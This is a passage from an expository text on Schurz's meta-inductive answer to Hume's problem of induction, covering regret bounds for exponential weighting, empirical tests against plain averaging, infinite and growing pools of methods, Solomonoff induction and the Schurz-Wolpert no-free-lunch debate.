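The three forecasters in the previous section gave the first four days probabilities of 0.0729, 0.0625 and 0.0064. Their average is about 0.0473, so her total loss is 3.05, compared with 2.62 for the best forecaster. The difference, her regret, is 0.43, well below the limit of ln 3, or about 1.10.

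In the betting example, if she gives one dollar to each of the three gamblers and leaves it with them, she has $2.27 after four days. If she had given all three dollars to the best gambler, she would have $3.50. However long the betting goes on, she will have at least a third of what she would have had by giving everything to the best gambler. The shortfall in dollars may be huge, but a factor of three adds only a fixed amount to the logarithmic loss.

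### Why square loss is easier than absolute loss

For other loss functions, exp(−η × loss) can take the place of the probability in this proof. The meta-inductivist then needs a prediction for which, whichever event follows, exp(−η × her loss) is at least as large as the weighted average of exp(−η × loss) over the methods in the pool. If she can find such a prediction in every round, her total regret never exceeds (ln *m*) / η.

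Under square loss with η = ½, the ordinary weighted average always meets this condition. Her total regret is then at most 2 ln *m*, or about 4.6 points for ten methods, however many rounds there are. Under absolute loss, no value of η makes the proof work, and the example of the lucky guessers shows that no other proof could work either.

The difference comes from what she gains by averaging when the methods disagree. Under square loss, her loss is then smaller than the average of theirs, as the earlier example of convexity showed, which makes up for her not knowing which method is better. Under absolute loss, her loss can equal their average, so she may gain nothing.

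This also explains why the lucky guessers are not a problem under square loss. Someone who predicts 0.5 in each of 1,000 rounds loses 250 points, while the luckiest of ten people guessing 0 or 1 loses about 476.

Such improvements have a limit. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that, except in trivial cases, a total regret proportional to ln *m* is the best any rule can guarantee, whatever the loss function.

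### When only yes or no will do

All these guarantees depend on averaging. If the meta-inductivist may predict only 0 or 1, no rule is optimal, however complicated it is.

The proof needs only two methods, one that always predicts 1 and one that always predicts 0. If a rule determines the forecaster's prediction from the past, an opponent who knows the rule can work out what she will predict and make the opposite happen, so she is wrong in every round. Exactly one of the two methods is right in each round, so after *n* rounds at least one of them has been right *n*/2 times or more. Her regret is therefore at least *n*/2, and her average regret is at least one half. The same sequence could occur in nature without an opponent, so a guarantee for every sequence has to cover it.

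A weaker guarantee remains for Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm, with its penalty factor β. If the best of *m* methods makes *M* mistakes, the algorithm makes at most

(log₂ *m* + *M* log₂(1/β)) / log₂(2/(1 + β))

With ten methods, β = ½ and a best method that errs 10 times, the weighted prediction errs at most 32 times. The bound is useful when some method is very accurate. But the factor multiplying *M* is always greater than 2, so if the best method is wrong half the time, the bound exceeds the total number of predictions and guarantees nothing.

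Ortner writes that a suitable β reduces the algorithm's regret to the order of √(*n* ln *m*) without randomising, and Schurz accepts this as an alternative to his own solution. Ortner's claim cannot be right for yes-or-no predictions, because the algorithm is a fixed rule, and no fixed rule can guarantee regret that low against the two constant methods (always "yes" and always "no").

### The price of randomising and of working as a group

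A meta-inductivist competing against the two constant methods can toss a fair coin and expect to be right half the time, whatever the opponent has planned. If she follows each method with probability proportional to its weight, her expected loss is the weighted average of the methods' losses, so the bounds for averaging apply to it, even when the loss function is not convex.

She gives up certainty about her actual record, since she may be unlucky. According to Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, allowing for a 5% chance of worse luck raises the bound on her regret over 1,000 rounds by up to 39 points, or 0.039 per round. Schurz, in an answer to Hume, rejects the assumption that the event does not depend on her random choice. That assumption still allows the opponent to know her rule and react to all her earlier choices, as long as he cannot foresee the next toss.

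Schurz's group of meta-inductivists needs no such assumption. But rounding to a whole number of people adds at most 1/(2*k*) to the average regret for a group of *k* members, which is 0.05 for ten people and 0.005 for a hundred. The result holds for every sequence of events, even if an opponent knows what each member will say.

However, the guarantee covers only the group's average, and an opponent can still choose one member and make her wrong every time. Schurz replies that if the members share their success equally, each does as well as the group, so cooperation overcomes the impossibility result. This is a good solution for people who can pool their winnings, but the impossibility result still stands for someone who has to make a single yes-or-no decision alone and live with the outcome.

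### Which rivals it dominates

Optimality leaves open whether some other rule is just as good. In 2008, *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game* announced meta-inductive strategies that dominate every non-inductive one. Schurz's later theorems specify the rivals more closely. In the prediction game with averaging, exponential weighting dominates two classes of methods:

- methods that predict independently, without using the predictions of others
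- rules for combining or choosing predictions that are not themselves optimal for every pool and every sequence of events

The second class includes success-rate weighting and all rules that copy one favourite at a time. In the forecasting example, if it continues to rain three days out of four, success-rate weighting keeps predicting 0.61 and loses about 0.44 per day under absolute loss. The best forecaster loses 0.30 per day, and the average loss of exponential weighting approaches that figure.

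The same reasoning applies to any rule that is not optimal. In some game, the rule keeps falling behind the best method in the pool. Exponential weighting catches up with the best method in that game, so it beats the rule there. If the rule is itself in the pool, exponential weighting does at least as well in the long run in every other game. For an independent method, Putnam's argument provides the game in which it falls behind, a world where that method fails and another succeeds.

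Exponential weighting does not dominate other optimal rules, such as the 2008 rule. Neither can beat the other in the long run, but they can differ in the short run. In simulations with Paul Thorn, Schurz found that exponential weighting was better at avoiding large regrets, while the 2008 rule did better on regular sequences because it drops unsuccessful methods immediately. Dominance also requires only one world in which the rival does worse, so it doesn't show how common such worlds are. The no-free-lunch theorems address that question.

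None of these results guarantees good predictions if every method in the pool is poor. With the three forecasters who always say 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the meta-inductivist can never predict less than 0.2, because her prediction is an average of theirs. If it never rains again, she will lose at least 0.2 every day under absolute loss, even though her regret will approach zero. Schurz therefore recommends using meta-induction on top of other methods, and thinks it is always reasonable to look for better ones to add to the pool.

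## Does weighting by past success work better in practice than simpler rules?

The theorems allow the meta-inductivist to trail the best method by a wide margin for hundreds of rounds. In simulations and in tests on real forecasts, she usually stays much closer to it. However, a plain average of all the predictions, which needs no track records, often does as well as a weighted average or better.

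### Every possible run of twenty days

Schurz's early work used simulations mainly to accompany the mathematics, as in *Local, General and Universal Prediction Strategies* (Schurz 2008). He also simulated games against deceivers, which test the rules against hostile opponents but provide little evidence about how the rules perform on ordinary sequences.

Schurz's later simulations with Paul Thorn covered every possible sequence of twenty binary events, just over a million. The pool had three methods. Majority induction predicts whichever event has been more common so far, or 0.5 if the two are tied. Majority anti-induction predicts the opposite, and the third method always predicts 0.5. Imitate-the-best, the 2008 rule and exponential weighting all had access to these three methods.

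Two of the sequences show how the rules differ. The table gives scores out of 20 under absolute loss, assuming that imitate-the-best breaks ties in favour of majority induction and that the 2008 rule starts from the plain average.

| Method | Twenty rainy days | Rainy and dry days alternate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority induction | 19.5 | 5.0 |
| Majority anti-induction | 0.5 | 15.0 |
| Always 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
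| Imitate-the-best | 19.5 | 14.0 |
| 2008 rule | 19.0 | 14.5 |
| Exponential weighting | 18.4 | 13.6 |

All three meta-inductive rules do well on both sequences, which no method in the pool does. Exponential weighting, the slowest to drop losing methods, loses the most accuracy in doing so.

Averaged over all the sequences, each of the six methods scores exactly 10 points under absolute loss. But majority induction and imitate-the-best score very badly on some sequences. Exponential weighting never falls far below 10, because one method in its pool always scores 10.

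Most of these sequences are irregular. When Schurz and Thorn gave equal importance to every possible number of rainy days, from none to twenty, regular sequences counted for much more. Majority induction then came first under absolute loss, with the three meta-inductive rules close behind. Under square loss, all three meta-inductive rules beat every method in the pool, and exponential weighting came first.

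A cautious constant prediction is hard to beat when past events reveal little about future ones. In another simulation, each event was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and all sequences counted equally. Always predicting 0.5, which is never off by more than 0.4, scored 14.7 out of 20 on average, while predicting the average of past events scored 14.0. The 2008 rule and exponential weighting scored between the two because they had to learn which method predicted better.

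### Which city is larger?

Thorn and Schurz, in *Attractivity Weighting*, tested the 2008 rule on twenty real data sets, on subjects ranging from city populations to professors' salaries and the fertility of fish. Each task was to say which of two objects ranks higher, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The pool consisted of simple cues, such as whether a city has a university. This cue favours a city with a university over one without, and makes no prediction if both or neither have one.

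For each data set, Thorn and Schurz shuffled the pairs of objects into 1,000 different sequences, which gave 20,000 games. The main rivals were:

- take-the-best, which copies the most accurate cue that makes a prediction for the pair
- Franklin's rule, a form of success-rate weighting
- Dawes's rule, which gives cues equal weight
- multiple linear regression, which fits weights to the objects seen so far

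Take-the-best usually did slightly better than the 2008 rule, but in only four of the twenty data sets did its lead ever exceed 0.01 per round. Franklin's rule did about as well as these two, and regression was generally the strongest. When Thorn and Schurz added Franklin's rule, Dawes's rule and regression to the pool, attractivity weighting stayed close to the best of them from early in the games.

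The 2008 rule lost very little in the short run, but this test cannot show that it is better than copying one cue, because its predictions matched those of take-the-best 98% of the time. The data also favoured rules that copy a favourite, because a cue's accuracy did not depend on who was using it. Thorn and Schurz contrast this with people choosing where to fish. If everyone goes to the place with the best past catches, they crowd each other out and catch little.

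Equal weighting did not win here, but the conditions were unusually good for learning from records, because the facts about the cities did not change and the games included every pair in the data set. Even Dawes's rule relied partly on the record, since it reversed any cue that had been wrong more often than right.

Schurz and Thorn later returned to the same data sets with 100 games of 100 comparisons each, and added exponential weighting. Under absolute loss, imitate-the-best usually came first among the meta-inductive rules and exponential weighting came last. Under square loss, exponential weighting beat the other two meta-inductive rules in all twenty data sets and the best single cue in fifteen. A weighted average can beat the best single cue because square loss favors averaging when cues disagree.

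### Eight seasons of football tips

The cues were fixed rules, but the two philosophers also tried meta-induction on human forecasters. Monash University runs a contest in which people state the probability that a given team will win each Australian Football League match. The philosophers used 1,514 matches from 2005 to 2012 and the 31 contestants who had forecast at least three quarters of them.

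The most successful player had a success rate of 0.617 under absolute loss. Imitate-the-best reached 0.613, the 2008 rule 0.610 and exponential weighting 0.606. For 31 methods and 1,514 rounds, the theorem limits exponential weighting's shortfall from the top player to 0.084, and the observed shortfall was 0.011. Under square loss, all three rules came closer to the top player, and exponential weighting was the best of them.

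This is a good result, because nobody could have known at the start which player would finish first, and the lead changed often. But the comparison left out the plain average of the 31 tips, so the test shows that meta-induction is a good substitute for knowing the best forecaster in advance, not whether weighting the tips by track record is better than averaging them equally.

### Why plain averages are hard to beat

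In 2004 the economists James Stock and Mark Watson combined forecasts of output growth in seven countries. The combinations that did best were those that reacted least to the forecasts' recent performance, such as the plain average. They called this the "forecast combination puzzle", because weights based on past performance should do better than weights that ignore it. In 2023 Xiaoqian Wang and colleagues reviewed fifty years of research on combining forecasts and reported that the simple average still often outperforms more complicated weightings.

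Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis argued in 2009 that errors in estimating the weights explain much of the puzzle. Suppose two forecasters predict inflation. Neither is biased, their errors are independent, and their average squared errors are 1.0 and 1.2. The best weights are inversely proportional to these numbers, so the better forecaster should get about 55%. The combined forecast then has an expected squared error of 0.545, compared with 0.550 under equal weights. Even if we knew exactly how accurate each forecaster was, using the best weights instead of equal ones would reduce the expected squared error by less than 1%.

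In practice she has to estimate the weights. If she has twenty past forecasts from each person and the errors follow a normal distribution, her estimate of the better forecaster's weight will typically be wrong by about 11 percentage points. Her expected squared error then rises to about 0.57, which is worse than with equal weights. To match equal weights, she would need about 120 past forecasts from each person, which would take thirty years to collect if they forecast quarterly.

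Correlated errors make the problem worse. Forecasters read the same news and use similar models, so they tend to be wrong together. If the errors in the example have a correlation of 0.9, the best weights are 94% and 6%. If the correlation is 0.95, the best weights are 134% and −34%, and the negative weight moves the combined forecast away from the weaker forecaster's. Twenty past forecasts are too few to reliably tell these two cases apart.

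Attractivity weighting avoids such extreme weights because it uses only each forecaster's own losses, but for the same reason it cannot detect duplicates. If three forecasters have equal records and two of them always say the same thing, each gets a third of the weight, so the shared opinion counts twice. If each has an average squared error of 1 and the two opinions have independent errors, the combined forecast has an expected squared error of 0.56. Giving each opinion half the weight would reduce it to 0.50. The plain average of the three forecasters has the same fault.

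Meta-induction can itself create duplicates if many people practise it. Schurz simulated a population in which people could copy only successful neighbours. Reliable experts made up 1% of the population, and within 100 rounds their knowledge had spread widely among the rest. Copying clearly helps when most people know nothing, but in other simulations it made the group's average judgement less accurate. A group's average is accurate partly because its members' independent errors cancel, and people who copy the same leader also copy that leader's errors. Schurz concludes that a population needs some members who keep learning independently.

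Exponential weighting also adapts slowly when the best forecaster changes. Suppose one forecaster does better than another by 0.1 per round for 100 rounds, and then the second does better by the same margin. Exponential weighting takes another 100 rounds to give them equal weight again, and until then it favours the forecaster that now does worse. Equal weighting avoids this mistake, but it also gained nothing from the first forecaster's lead. A variant of exponential weighting called fixed share recovers faster because it returns a little weight to every method after each round. Schurz notes that it can keep up with a changing sequence of best methods if the changes become rare enough relative to the number of rounds.

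### Stacking

Some of these problems disappear when there is plenty of data and the new cases resemble the old ones. Stacking, a method of combining algorithms, suits this situation. A programmer trains each algorithm on one part of the data and has it predict the part she held back. She then fits a formula that combines these predictions as accurately as possible. Because the algorithms have not seen those cases, she does not reward one that has merely memorised its training data.

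Attractivity weighting scores each method separately, whereas stacking evaluates their combined predictions. Stacking can therefore give little weight to an accurate method that adds nothing to the others, and more weight to a less accurate one that is correct in cases where the others fail.

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert, who introduced stacking in 1992, gives an example from the study of networks in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021). The task is to predict which pairs of points in a network are connected when the data show only some of the links. Wolpert reports that stacking combined 203 link-prediction algorithms and outperformed them, without prior assumptions about which were better.

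The result shows that learned combinations can work very well with a large and varied pool, but the comparison was with single algorithms, so we don't know how much of the gain a plain average would have achieved. A network also has many known links to learn from, while an economist may have only a few dozen past forecasts. Stacking relies on the held-back cases being a fair guide to the new ones, the kind of assumption Hume questioned.

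### Adding the average to the pool

None of these results conflicts with the theorem, which compares the meta-inductivist with the best method in the pool. The plain average is not in the pool unless she adds it, and it can be more accurate than every method in the pool. In the inflation example, the two forecasters have squared errors of 1.0 and 1.2, while their average has 0.55. A meta-inductivist who matches the better forecaster achieves what the theorem guarantees, but her squared error is still almost twice that of the plain average.

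She can add the average as another method, much as Thorn and Schurz added regression and Dawes's rule. In the long run she will then do at least as well as the average too. But with ten forecasters plus their average, the bound on her regret after 100 rounds, or 25 years of quarterly forecasts, is 0.27 per round. Losses range only from 0 to 1, so that bound is not very reassuring. Her actual regret would probably be much smaller, as it was in the football contest, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

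Wolpert doubts, for a related reason, that the guarantees support much of what scientists do. Scientists consider only a few theories at a time and do not revise their choice after every observation, whereas the meta-inductivist updates her weights every round. Considering few theories actually tightens the bound, but revising infrequently does depart from the game the theorem describes.

Equal weights have no comparable guarantee, and they can fail badly when forecasters differ greatly in skill. Suppose one of ten weather forecasters is always right and the other nine always say 0.5. The plain average loses 0.45 every day under absolute loss. After ten days, exponential weighting gives the good forecaster about 99% of the weight. For a panel of economists with similar training and short records, the plain average is the sensible starting point. The case for weighting by past success is much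 stronger when the pool may include both experts and people who are guessing.

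## What limits the guarantee?

The regret bound covers a finite pool of methods and holds for every possible sequence of events. Critics have questioned both features. People could propose endlessly many methods, so a guarantee for a finite pool may cover too few of them. A general advantage for meta-induction also seems to contradict the no-free-lunch theorem from machine learning, according to which all prediction methods do equally well on average if every possible sequence of events counts equally.

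### Infinite pools

Arnold (2010) argues in *Can the Best-Alternative Justification Solve Hume's Problem?* that meta-induction provably stops working if the meta-inductivist faces infinitely many rival methods. The bound on her regret contains ln *m*, which grows without limit as *m*, the number of methods, grows.

The guarantee can fail if the pool contains every possible endless list of daily forecasts, each saying "rain" or "dry" for each day. Whatever the weather, one of these lists has been right every day. If an opponent always brings about the weather the meta-inductivist considers less likely, the meta-inductivist loses at least half a point a day under absolute loss. Since the best list loses nothing, her average regret is at least one half, however long the game lasts.

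Schurz replies that people have finite minds and can follow only finitely many methods, and that methods they can't access are irrelevant to what they should do. He also considers a pool that includes a finite random selection of such lists. The lists don't change in response to results, so in a regular world they soon fall behind. If it rains for 100 days in a row, the luckiest of 1,000 random lists will typically be right on about 66 days, while a rule that predicts the previous day's weather will be wrong at most once.

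This is a reasonable answer for someone who has a list of methods and wants to use them well. But the guarantee then depends on which methods she knows about, and that can change.

### A pool that keeps growing

Sterkenburg (2022), in *The Metainductive Justification of Induction*, argues that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that still holds when new forecasting methods join the pool. If someone proposes a new method on day 1,000, a theorem about the original pool does not cover it. A sceptic can always propose another method, so a guarantee limited to the methods known at the start is a weak answer to Hume.

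Schurz proved that meta-induction remains optimal even if the pool grows without limit, provided that the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. The condition comes from the term ln *m* / *n* in the regret bound. If the pool gains one method a day, this term is about 0.007 after 1,000 days and continues to shrink, but if the pool doubles every day, it stays at 0.69.

Schurz's condition is that *m*/*e*ⁿ tends to zero, which is slightly too weak. A pool that doubles every day satisfies it, because 2ⁿ grows more slowly than *e*ⁿ. Yet such a pool can contain every possible list of *n* forecasts, one of which always fits the past perfectly. The condition has to be that ln *m* / *n* tends to zero.

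A meta-inductivist can add new methods to her pool. The procedure is easiest to show with logarithmic loss. Whenever a new method brings the pool to *m* methods, she gives it 1/*m* of the total weight and reduces the other weights in proportion. Between arrivals, she updates the weights as usual.

Suppose the pool has now reached *M* methods. A method that arrived as number *m* started with a share of 1/*m*. Later arrivals multiplied that share by *m*/(*m* + 1), then by (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2), and so on up to (*M* − 1)/*M*. Most of these numbers cancel, so apart from the effects of its own record, the method has a share of 1/*M*. By the argument used earlier for a fixed pool, it follows that

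her loss since the method arrived ≤ the method's loss since it arrived + ln *M*

This holds for every method, whenever it arrived. With 1,000 methods, ln *M* is about 6.9, which is only about 0.007 a day over 1,000 days. For a method that arrived ten days ago, it is 0.69 a day, the same as the loss from always predicting 0.5. So even if the new method had been right every day, she might have done no better than someone who ignored it.

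Mathematically, Schurz can therefore give Sterkenburg the kind of optimality he asks for, but the guarantee is weak for recently added methods. Whether it applies depends on how fast people invent methods, and Schurz has to appeal to human limitations to rule out exponential growth in their number. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, published in 2025, still lists both the growing number of methods and this appeal among the serious challenges to his argument. The theorem also gives no reason to think the next new method will do badly, which is why Sterkenburg thinks meta-induction can at best support relying on science "for now".

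### Methods that reverse on a chosen date

Exponential growth in the number of methods is fairly plausible, because a simple recipe can produce enormous numbers of them. The recipe comes from a puzzle by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald observed so far is green, so it also fits the description "grue". But anyone who predicts that emeralds will continue to be "grue" expects them to be blue after that date, not green.

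A Goodman-type method makes the same predictions as ordinary induction until a chosen date, and the opposite predictions from then on. The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji pointed out that if the date is tomorrow, the method has the same record as ordinary induction but disagrees with it about tomorrow. So ordinary induction cannot have a better record than every conceivable rival.

Schurz replies that he was comparing induction with methods people have used, such as astrology and religious divination. Nobody has used a Goodman-type method, and most people would not regard it as a single method. But he accepts that the problem is serious in theory, because someone could add such methods to the pool and calculate how well they would have done.

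Shogenji's own solution is to let the Goodman-type methods cancel out. He argues that it would be arbitrary to add only the one that reverses tomorrow. Suppose the meta-inductivist adds 1,000 of them, one reversing on each of the next 1,000 days. Only one predicts that tomorrow's emerald will be blue, while the other 999 and ordinary induction predict green. All 1,001 methods have the same record, so green gets about 99.9% of the weight.

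Schurz objects that this works only if each method reverses once. If methods may switch back and forth on any of the next three days, there are eight possible patterns of predictions for those days. Four begin with green and four with blue, so the weight for tomorrow is evenly split. Looking further ahead adds the same number of patterns to each side.

Shogenji also tried a criterion from statistics that penalises a formula for each number its user can adjust to fit the data. A Goodman-type method has an extra number, the date of the reversal. Schurz answers that nobody adjusts this date to fit the data, because all future dates fit the past equally well. Once someone fixes the date, nothing is left to adjust, so there is no penalty. The criterion also relies on inductive assumptions about how errors behave.

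His own solution is for the meta-inductivist to track only the base methods from which the Goodman-type methods are built, such as ordinary induction and its opposite, using a rule that can adapt when a different method becomes the most successful. She then does as well in the long run as any combination of these base methods, provided that the number of switches between them grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

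Switches have to be rare for the guarantee to be useful. With two base methods, 1,000 days and at most ten switches, there are about 5 × 10²³ ways to choose which method to follow each day. The regret bound depends on this number only through its logarithm, so it is still 0.165 per day if she knows the length of the game in advance. For 100,000 days and at most ten switches, it falls to about 0.022. But if switches are allowed every day, the bound for 1,000 days is 0.59, which is useless because anyone can keep the loss to 0.5 per day by always predicting 0.5. The fixed-share rule comes close to the two useful bounds while keeping track of only two weights.

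This protects her from losing much to rare reversals, but it does not show that tomorrow's emerald will be green. If emeralds turned blue tomorrow, she would be wrong then and probably for some days afterwards.

The solution also depends on which methods count as basic. Schurz chooses "qualitative" ones, roughly those whose rules mention no particular date. Someone could instead start with the method that reverses tomorrow and its exact opposite. From that starting point, ordinary induction is the method that switches tomorrow. This person would have the same guarantee but would predict blue, so optimality alone gives no reason to prefer one starting point over the other.

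### A pool of every computable predictor

A more ambitious response to the pool problem is to include every method a computer could carry out. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff explored this idea in 1964, and *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains what it would achieve and why it fails.

There are infinitely many computable predictors, but they can be numbered, because each corresponds to a computer program and a program is a finite text. The meta-inductivist can therefore give the first a starting weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. The weights add up to 1, and every method has some. Under logarithmic loss, it follows that

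her regret towards a method ≤ −ln(its starting weight)

The tenth method starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so her total loss can exceed that method's by at most 6.9 points, however long the game lasts and whatever happens.

The guarantee can therefore hold even when the pool is infinite. The pool of all possible forecast lists was worse because nobody can number all the endless lists, so she could not have given each a positive weight. But even when the methods can be numbered, the bound depends on a method's place in the numbering. It is 693 points for the thousandth method, and no single bound covers the whole pool.

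If all possible methods are computable, as seems plausible for methods that people can devise, this looks like exactly what Schurz needs. The trouble is that the predictor that combines them is not computable itself. The proof adapts Putnam's argument that every method fails somewhere:

1. Suppose a computer program could calculate the meta-inductivist's predictions.
2. Someone could run it each day to find out how likely she considers rain. If she gives rain a probability above one half, the day is dry. Otherwise, it rains.
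3. A computer can generate this weather, so one of the methods in the pool predicts it perfectly and has no loss.
4. She gives the actual weather a probability of at most one half every day, so she loses at least 0.69 points a day. Her regret towards the perfect method grows without limit.
5. But the bound limits this regret to a fixed number. So there can be no such program.

She cannot calculate the average over the pool, because no program can list all the programs that always deliver a prediction and leave out those that sometimes run forever.

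Solomonoff proposed a way around the problem, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin made precise. It widens the pool to include programs that may get stuck, and a computer can list every program in this wider pool. The computer can then estimate the combined probability of any sequence of events, with estimates that rise towards the true value and never exceed it. But a prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, and estimates of the ratio can move in either direction. They converge on the true ratio, but in general no one can tell how close they are at any given time.

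Sterkenburg considers how a forecaster would use such a method. She has to announce a prediction before tomorrow comes, so she has to stop calculating at some point. If a computable rule tells her when to stop, the method she is using is computable, and the proof above applies to it. If no computable rule tells her when to stop, it is hard to see how she could follow the method. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

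Stronger computers would not help. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) considers programs that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can. A more powerful oracle makes the old combined predictor computable, but it also makes new rival predictors possible, and the predictor that combines those is not computable even with that oracle. The paper studies a special kind of oracle that avoids this regress, but real forecasters have no oracle.

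They can, however, choose a smaller pool. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) uses the primitive recursive predictors, which are programs in which the maximum number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before the loop starts. A computer can list these programs and combine them. The combined method lies outside the pool, as the diagonal argument requires, but a computer can still run it. The pool covers practically every forecasting program in use, though not every possible one. The paper also proves that no computable predictor can compete with all computable predictors on every sequence.

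*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) instead compares a universal predictor with any rival, even one that no computer could imitate. Its bound holds for every sequence, but becomes weaker the more information the rival has about that sequence. The bound would guarantee very little against a clairvoyant who knew the future.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert proved theorems in the 1990s that seem to imply that the meta-inductivist can't expect meta-induction to do better than guessing, even if she is satisfied with her pool.

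*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with three breakfasts of oatmeal, each either tasty or not. We can use three days of weather instead, with 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, which gives eight possible sequences. The table shows how many days three simple methods predict correctly in each sequence. The second and third methods predict rain on the first day.

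| Weather | Always rain | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each method gets all three days right in one sequence, two days right in three sequences, one day right in three, and no days right in one. The same is true of all 128 rules that predict yes or no from the weather so far. Whatever the weather so far, the next day is rainy in half of the sequences that match it and dry in the other half, so any prediction is right in half of them.

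A forecaster who always predicts 0.5 has an average score of 1.5 too, and scores 1.5 in every sequence. This is also why all the methods in the twenty-day simulations had the same average score under absolute loss.

Whether all methods do equally well on average depends on the loss function. Under square loss, always predicting 0.5 does better on average than any yes-or-no rule, as in the example of the lucky guessers. But this advantage comes only from caution, because if all sequences count equally, past weather can't help anyone improve on 0.5.

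In *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, Schurz (2016) calls the no free lunch theorem a radicalised version of Hume's scepticism. Hume argued that we have no reason to expect induction to do better than guessing, whereas the theorem appears to give us a reason to expect that it won't. The theorem also seems to contradict Schurz's own theorem that meta-induction dominates many other methods, since a method that never does worse and sometimes does better should do better on average.

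### Wolpert's reading

An obvious objection is that real weather has patterns, so the sequences should not all get equal weight. Wolpert answers that the theorem does not require anyone to believe they are equally likely. He regards the equal average as a mathematical tool for comparing methods. It shows that whenever one method does better than another on some sequences, it does correspondingly worse on the rest.

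He adds that a critic who says some sequences are more probable than others must also say which ones. Some probability distributions over the eight sequences favour the first method in the table, while others favour the second. If we average over all these distributions, the methods come out equal again. So anyone defending a method must give a reason for choosing a distribution that favours it.

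Wolpert does not dispute the regret bounds, and explains them by how the errors of different methods are related. The no-free-lunch theorem compares the separately averaged performance of two methods, which does not determine how they compare on particular sequences.

Suppose method A beats method B by 9 points on one of ten sequences, and B beats A by 1 point on each of the other nine. Their averages are equal, but B's largest shortfall is 9 points and A's is only 1.

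Exponential weighting resembles A. In the twenty-day simulations, it gained a lot on the most regular sequences but lost a little on many irregular ones.

Wolpert calls these differences "head-to-head" distinctions and accepts that they are free lunches. But he points out that they give no reason to choose one method over another under standard Bayesian decision theory. Someone who considers the ten sequences equally likely and cares only about her expected score should be indifferent between A and B. He therefore rejects Schurz's claim to have solved Hume's problem.

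### Schurz's answer

Schurz replies that taking an equal average amounts to assuming a uniform prior. A method's average score over eight sequences equals its expected score when each sequence has a probability of 1/8. Averaging over all probability distributions instead requires a similar assumption about how to weight the distributions. If that weighting treats the eight sequences alike, each again has a probability of 1/8.

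Schurz is right about this, but his example is misleading. He imagines a coin of unknown bias, treats all biases as equally likely, and calculates that the probability of heads is one half. That is true of the first toss, but after two heads, Laplace's rule gives a third head a probability of three quarters. A uniform distribution over biases therefore allows learning, whereas a uniform distribution over sequences leaves the probability at one half however many heads have come up.

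The main objection to treating the equal average as neutral is that a person who gives every sequence the same probability is certain that the past is no guide to the future, rather than suspending judgement about it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report a similar criticism from computer scientists in 1995, who described a world where the past is no guide as one in which learning is impossible. Unsurprisingly, all methods are equally good in such a world.

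The uniform prior also explains how the two theorems can both be true. If infinite sequences have the probabilities that a fair coin would produce, any method without access to future outcomes has a long-run success rate of one half, with probability 1. The worlds in which some method does better, and in which meta-induction can prove superior, have a total probability of zero.

The worlds in which meta-induction dominates inferior methods are possible even though the uniform prior gives them a total probability of zero. Every infinite sequence of coin tosses also has probability zero, yet one of them will occur. There are uncountably many of these worlds, but under the uniform prior they have no influence on the average. Schurz argues that nobody should exclude them in advance, since they are the only worlds in which intelligent prediction has any chance of success.

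This removes the contradiction in the long run. The contradiction remains over a finite number of rounds, because every sequence then has a positive probability and exponential weighting succeeds in some sequences but has small regrets in others. Schurz considers a small regret acceptable because meta-induction reaches high scores when the world is regular and avoids heavy losses when it is not. He remarks that Wolpert's head-to-head distinctions come close to this defence.

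Schurz and Wolpert therefore agree on most of the mathematics. They disagree about whether limiting one's worst regret is a good reason for choosing a method. Wolpert is right that it is not a good reason for someone who considers all sequences equally likely. But someone who has no idea how likely they are has no expected score to maximise, so a guarantee that holds for every sequence is worth having. Schurz has shown that such a person can use meta-induction without contradicting the no-free-lunch theorem, but not that she should expect it to predict better than a coin toss.

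Part of the dispute comes from a misunderstanding. Wolpert accuses Schurz of recommending a prior that gives equal probability to each possible number of rainy days instead of to each sequence. Over three days, this prior gives a probability of 1/4 to rain every day and 1/12 to each sequence with two rainy days. Wolpert objects that statistical physics successfully treats all arrangements of particles, rather than all frequencies, as equally likely. Schurz answers that he recommends no particular prior, and that the physics concerns objective probabilities, whereas a prior is a degree of belief.

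### Choosing the worst method on purpose

One of Wolpert's examples concerns cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between methods. A programmer holds back some of her data, tests each method on it, and uses the one that does best. In anti-cross-validation she uses the one that does worst, which is the right choice in a world where the method that did better in the test always does worse afterwards. Wolpert shows that, for some probability distributions, anti-cross-validation does better than random guessing and cross-validation does worse. So he denies that a method such as meta-induction will succeed whenever any method does.

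Schurz accepts the example but says that it does not affect his theorem, because the meta-inductivist in the example cannot see what her opponent predicts. If she adds anti-cross-validation to her pool, she will do as well as it does in the long run wherever it is the best method available. This is a good reply, and it again makes the guarantee depend on which methods are in the pool. An opponent could then do the opposite of her new, larger method, and she would have to add that opponent's method too.

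Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the theorems support a weaker conclusion than the one Wolpert draws. They see no reason to accept a uniform distribution over possible worlds, or any other distribution, and they deny that people must prove the world favours a learning method before using it. Without the uniform distribution, the theorems show only that any method that uses only data fails in some situation where another method succeeds.

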